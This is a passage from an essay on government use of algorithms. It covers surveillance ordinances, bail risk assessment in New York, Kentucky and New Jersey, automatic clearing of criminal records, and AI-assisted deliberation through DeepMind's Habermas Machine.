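Local surveillance ordinances come closest to what Green proposes. Santa Clara County in California passed the first in 2016, and more than 20 American cities and counties now have one. The police typically have to publish a report on a new tool's purpose, cost and likely effects, then get the elected council's approval before buying it. These ordinances address the second of the four conditions for standing in for a decision, because they require the body with authority to decide openly.

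Public votes on a technology often go in its favour. In 2023 San Diego's privacy board unanimously advised the city council to reject 500 streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers, and the council approved them anyway. Residents at least knew which councillors had voted for the cameras and could vote against them at the next election. A council may also vote on whether to buy a tool without discussing what should happen when it is wrong.

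The ordinances are also easy to weaken. New York City's version requires the police to publish their policies on surveillance tools but doesn't require a vote. The city's inspector general found in 2022 that the policies used much the same general language for different tools. San Francisco voters passed a measure in March 2024 that lets the police try new surveillance technology for up to a year before asking for approval. Its supporters argued that the approval process had slowed the police down. If people openly choose less oversight, as they did in San Francisco, the objection that nobody asked them no longer applies.

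### Do algorithms leave better evidence than people?

*The Automated State* (2024), a law review article, lists critics' charges against government algorithms, including that agencies can't give reasons for decisions made by opaque systems. But an official who decides by instinct may leave even less to investigate.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. If a manager rejects a Black applicant, the manager can give an innocent reason and may even believe it. Nobody can rerun the interview with a white applicant who is otherwise identical. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one entry, run it again and compare the results. The investigator can also examine what its designers told it to predict and which data they used. The argument depends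 on laws that make organisations keep the data and the model, and let outsiders examine them.

Several of the failures described above support their case. Amsterdam measured its fraud model's bias before using it widely, and Michigan could count how many of MiDAS's accusations were wrong. Few welfare offices could produce comparable figures for their caseworkers. But the evidence an algorithm can leave is only useful if a forum can get hold of it. Houston's teachers couldn't use the records because a company owned them, and many American agencies couldn't find basic documents about their own algorithms.

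Vagle is more pessimistic about the police. He accepts that automation may increase accountability in some cases, but expects the secrecy of AI systems and people's tendency to trust them to cancel most of the benefit. He calls AI an "accountability sink", meaning that it absorbs the blame for an error and nobody has to answer for it. The trials with judges count against his assumption that people in the justice system generally trust machines too much. But judges hear from both sides before they decide, while a detective with a facial recognition match may not hear an opposing view until after the arrest.

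Vagle also stresses that the police couldn't look inside the software that identified Lipps, but they didn't need to, because checking where she had been on the day of the fraud would have cleared her. A supervisor could have asked for that check before anyone requested a warrant. A full record of how the software compared the two faces would help an engineer improve it, but it wouldn't show Lipps why nobody checked or give her a way to hold anyone to account.

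## When does a technical fix help?

Working around a conflict can be humane. Someone in jail because he can't raise $2,500 may lose his job while legislators argue about who jails are for. Weinberg's claim that a fix buys time is most convincing in such cases, if both sides can accept the fix for now.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper principle. One judge may think that prison should deter crime and another that it should give offenders what they deserve, but both can agree that a third burglary calls for a longer sentence than a first. Sunstein thinks such agreements keep society stable and let people who disagree show each other respect. An argument over first principles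 may never end, and ending it may require one side to give up its deepest beliefs.

In the 1980s, members of the US Sentencing Commission couldn't agree on the purpose of punishment, so they settled the dispute by starting mostly from the average sentences judges had been giving. Training a risk model on past cases is a similar shortcut with the same weakness, because both carry over whatever was unfair in the old decisions.

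People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what it means in practice. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech as an example and says that such agreements make it possible to write constitutions. They are much less useful to a programmer, because if a legislature agrees only that fraud is bad, someone else has to choose the threshold for investigating it.

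Sunstein's argument is about agreements, so it can justify a fix only if people on both sides accepted it. Police officers and their critics both wanted body cameras, for different reasons. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed the city's fraud model when consulted, and nobody consulted the Australians who received Robodebt notices.

### What better prediction could do for bail

Bail is a good test of this argument. In most American courts, a judge can set a sum of money that a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. People who want fewer prisoners dislike cash bail because it keeps poor defendants in jail. People who worry more about crime can dislike it too, because a dangerous defendant with money can leave. Both groups might accept a risk score in place of cash bail, if the score predicts better than judges do.

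Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the simulation mentioned earlier that found large possible cuts in crime or jailing. They used about 758,000 bail cases from New York City. The test was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

The researchers got around this by comparing strict and lenient judges, who saw similar defendants because cases went to whoever was on duty. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour is on record, and let the algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. If the remaining 80 behave better than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge.

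The algorithm did choose better than the judges. They had released nearly half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed a court date. The simulated drop in "crime" was 24.7%, and it was still about 23% when release rates had to be equal for each racial group.

In the headline figures, "crime" means missing a court date, because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return. The figures also depend on the assumption that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations.

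### Judges in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without payment unless the judge gave a reason not to. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the effects in more than a million cases. The share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016. The share who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly, because many of those spared bail would have found the money anyway.

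Judges could return to requiring money bail by writing a brief explanation. Something similar happened in Harris County, Texas. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal court found judges there had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

But the tool had some influence. Albright's research on Kentucky's judges used a change that altered the recommendations they received but not the predictions, and their decisions moved with the recommendations. An algorithm can't work out by itself which scores should lead to release, so it was a policy written by people that changed the judges' behaviour.

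A later Kentucky programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, with no bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, estimates that it cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. The effect was large because people could go home without a judge having to act. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. Whether the programme was worthwhile depends on how one weighs missed hearings against days in jail.

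### New Jersey's settlement

New Jersey introduced its risk tool as one part of a political settlement. A study of the state's jails on one day in October 2012 found that 1,547 people, 12% of the total, were there because they couldn't post bail of $2,500 or less. Rabner (2020), the state's chief justice, calls that study a catalyst for change. He set up a committee that included prosecutors, defence lawyers, advocacy groups and all three branches of government. Joseph Krakora, the state's public defender, said that getting so many of them to sign was the "single-most important reason" the reform succeeded. He was speaking to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that developed the tool.

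Each side got something it wanted without having to agree on what makes detention before trial just. Civil liberties groups got an end to most cash bail, and prosecutors got the power to ask a judge to hold a dangerous defendant without bail. That power required an amendment to the state constitution. The legislature passed the law in 2014, and voters approved the amendment that November.

*Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (Anderson, Redcross and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system has worked since January 2017. The tool uses nine factors, mostly from a defendant's criminal history, to give scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime. State policy turns these scores into a recommendation and can override them. For example, a murder charge nearly always leads to a recommendation of detention. The attorney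 general's guidelines first said police could seek to book someone into jail at a score of 4 or more, and in May 2017 the threshold dropped to 3. Legislators didn't vote on the threshold, but it was public, and anyone who disliked it knew the attorney general was responsible.

Anderson and colleagues used trends from 2009 to mid-2016 to predict what would have happened without the reform. For July 2017, they found:

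| | Predicted | Actual | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests | 17,444 | 15,264 | −12.5% |
| People booked into jail | 3,445 | 3,573 | +3.7% (not significant) |
| Held 3 days or more | 2,743 | 2,303 | −16.0% |
| Held 10 days or more | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36.2% |
| Held 30 days or more | 1,106 | 744 | −32.8% |

About as many people went to jail as before, but many more left within a couple of days. Judges set cash bail as an initial condition of release only three times that year.

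The later record is mixed. According to the New Jersey Judiciary, about nine in ten defendants have come to court since the reform began, and fewer than 100 people at a time are now in jail over small bail amounts. Until 2019, under 14% of defendants were charged with a new indictable offence, New Jersey's equivalent of a felony, while awaiting trial. That share rose to about 20% during the pandemic, when courts were taking much longer to finish cases and people had more time to be charged again, and fell to 17.6% for people arrested in 2023. Charges for the most serious crimes and for gun offences stayed rare, at 1.5% of defendants in 2021 and 2022 and 1% in 2023. The racial gap in jail has not narrowed. Black people are 15% of the state's residents but made up about 54% of its jail population in 2012 and 56% in 2024.

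### What did the settlement add?

The evidence suggests that a tool is more likely to work when politicians have settled the dispute first, but a vote by the legislature wasn't enough in Kentucky. The difference was that New Jersey's law put tighter limits on the people who had to carry it out. It nearly abolished cash bail and doesn't let a judge detain anyone unless a prosecutor asks, while Kentucky's judges could return to cash bail whenever they gave a reason.

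New Jersey's judges still have plenty of discretion. They granted 49% of the 7,909 motions to detain people arrested in the first half of 2025, according to New Jersey Judiciary figures.

Several other things could explain New Jersey's better results:

- The reform came as a package, with deadlines for trials, a monitoring service, lawyers at every first hearing and a decision within 48 hours. Nobody can say how much of the change the risk tool produced.
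- Police made fewer arrests for minor offences. Newark was also reducing stop-and-frisk under a federal agreement, although the results looked similar when Anderson and colleagues left out its county.
- The number of people in jail awaiting trial had already fallen by about a fifth in 2016. Courts were preparing for the reform that year, so part of this drop may belong to it.
- Kentucky elects its judges and New Jersey appoints them. An elected judge has more reason to fear blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime.

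Arnold Ventures also paid for the New Jersey evaluation, though an independent research organisation, MDRC, carried it out.

A county can apparently make progress without a new state law. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the same tool in 2014, trained its judges and magistrates, and changed its policies. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* reports MDRC's finding that cash bail became less common, with no increase in missed hearings or new crime. Whether the people running the courts have agreed to act on the tool may matter more than a vote in the legislature.

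California shows what can happen when that agreement is missing. In 2018 its legislature passed a law to replace cash bail with risk assessment. The bail industry, which the law would have put out of business, collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. Some civil rights groups also opposed it, because they expected the scores to reproduce racial bias and thought judges would have too much power to detain people. The opposition was itself an incompletely theorised agreement, since bail companies and civil rights groups opposed the law for different reasons.

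Nobody can tell from the result whether voters wanted to keep cash bail or distrusted the algorithm. The vote also didn't affect the many California counties that already used risk tools alongside cash bail. The following March, the state's supreme court settled part of the dispute over cash bail without a risk tool, ruling that judges can't keep people in jail solely because they can't afford to pay.

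A settlement doesn't end the argument for good. In 2023, car thefts prompted New Jersey legislators to consider a bill on detaining people before trial. In *Testimony Opposed to A5189 S3777* (2023), the social justice group NJISJ argued that existing law was enough and that the bill could worsen racial disparities. But the two sides were arguing about who should be in jail, in front of the committee that could change the law.

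### Clearing criminal records

Many American states let people with old convictions ask a court to seal or erase them. The legislature has already decided who deserves this, so the remaining obstacle is the application process. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found in a 2020 study of Michigan that only 6.5% of people cleared their records within five years of becoming eligible. Many didn't know they could, or were put off by the fees, forms and court visits.

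People who cleared their criminal records earned about 22% more within a year than their earlier wages would have predicted, mostly because those without jobs found work. Few of them committed another crime. But they were a select group, determined enough to apply and respectable enough to persuade a judge.

In 2018, Pennsylvania passed the first law to seal eligible criminal records automatically, and it has since sealed records for more than a million people. Michigan's automatic system started in April 2023 and quickly cleared convictions for more than a million people. No petition process could have handled that many cases. Automatic sealing also puts the burden of missing paperwork on the state, whereas in Indiana and under Robodebt, people who took no action lost money.

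The law still has to define exactly who qualifies. Pennsylvania at first excluded people who owed court fines, but its legislature loosened that rule in 2020.

The economic results have been disappointing. In *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, Amanda Agan and colleagues (2024) found that removing an existing record did not improve people's employment on average, apart from a rise in gig work. They suggest that the harm happens early, when a record keeps someone out of jobs that would have led to better ones. A legislator may still support automatic clearing because they think people who have served their sentence deserve a clean record, whether or not it gets them a job. But one who voted for the law mainly to raise employment has reason to look for other measures as well.

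Clearing records also makes it harder to measure how well other policies work. When New Jersey expunges a case, it disappears from the courts' statistics, and the New Jersey Judiciary says that people with expunged low-level cases were generally less likely to be rearrested. Suppose 15 of 100 released defendants are rearrested, and the state then expunges the cases of 20 who weren't. The recorded rearrest rate rises from 15% to nearly 19%, even though nobody's behavior has changed. Some of the apparent increase in crime by people awaiting trial may be due to this effect.

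### Computing without a fix

Computer scientists can be useful in a political dispute even if they accept all the criticism of technological fixes. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) propose four roles, none of which requires a machine to settle the dispute.

Computing can serve as a **diagnostic** that measures a problem. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis programs were less accurate for women and people with darker skin, and Microsoft and IBM then improved theirs. But a measure can turn into a target. American regulators treat it as a warning sign when an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for another, and some firms now aim for 80% and check nothing else.

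Computing acts as a **formalizer** by making people state exactly what they want. Suppose a city can subsidize only one of two families at risk of eviction. The subsidy would reduce the first family's risk from 60% to 50%, or the second's from 30% to 5%. A city that wants the fewest evictions should help the second family, while one that wants to protect whoever is worst off should help the first. Both aims could be described as "preventing eviction", but whoever writes the program has to choose between them.

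Bail tools show how this can go wrong. The law is mainly concerned with defendants who might flee or hurt someone, but some tools predict any missed hearing, including those missed because the defendant couldn't get a bus. Abebe and colleagues say this makes defendants look more dangerous than they are. Defining the risk more narrowly would help, but there will be no public debate about the definition unless someone starts it.

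Computing can serve as a **rebuttal** by showing what a machine can't do. When US immigration officials wanted an algorithm to identify visa applicants who would contribute to society, a group of experts told them that no method could measure this reliably, and the government dropped the plan. Another example is the proof that a risk score can't satisfy every definition of fairness. But the objection that a tool doesn't work no longer applies once the tool works. Abebe and colleagues quote the surveillance scholar Kevin Haggerty, who wondered whether critics of security cameras would be "thrilled" if the cameras worked perfectly.

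Computing can be a **synecdoche**, a part that stands for the whole. More people will read about a welfare algorithm than about welfare, so the algorithm can draw attention to poverty. But it can also become a scapegoat if removing a biased program satisfies the public while the rules it applied stay in force.

These roles are modest, as Abebe and colleagues intended, but one of them can lead to something larger. Los Angeles used software to match homeless people with scarce housing. Better matching can't add housing, but it can show how much more is needed. A 2016 city strategy that drew on the system was followed by more money for low-income homes.

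### Can AI help people argue?

Software can also help people conduct a dispute in the open. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to look for common ground in small groups. Each person writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows members the draft with the broadest predicted support, then revises it in response to their criticism.

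The researchers reported their results in *Science* in 2024. Their experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, according to The Living Library's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points.

The human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals, so the 56% doesn't show that the machine would beat a skilled mediator. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another doubt in a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)*. People may trust the machine because they think it is objective, even though its designers had to choose how to rank the statements.

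Some political theorists think the Habermas Machine is itself a technological fix. *Towards Automating Deliberation* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) argues that participants have a secondary role because they respond to drafts instead of persuading each other. On this view, engineers have redefined democracy's problem as a lack of efficient discussion. A faster citizens' assembly does nothing for people who lack power, and it may draw attention away from the parties, unions and movements that could win them some. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that anger and friction help people understand what others value, and that a search for agreement can remove them.

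The objection is persuasive against anyone who would replace politics with such a system, but the designers are more cautious. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI could make it easier to combine many participants, serious discussion and political equality, which has long been difficult. A tool that lets thousands of people answer each other's arguments could improve on a consultation that nobody reads, even if it doesn't change who holds power.

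In the disputes where governments automate, a system that looks for the statement with the most support may favor a vague one, because vague statements are easier to agree on. Claimants and taxpayers might all endorse "catch fraud while treating honest people fairly" without settling how many honest people the agency may investigate for each fraud it finds. Researchers could test this by asking groups to agree on that number and checking whether members still accept it after hearing from someone who was wrongly accused.
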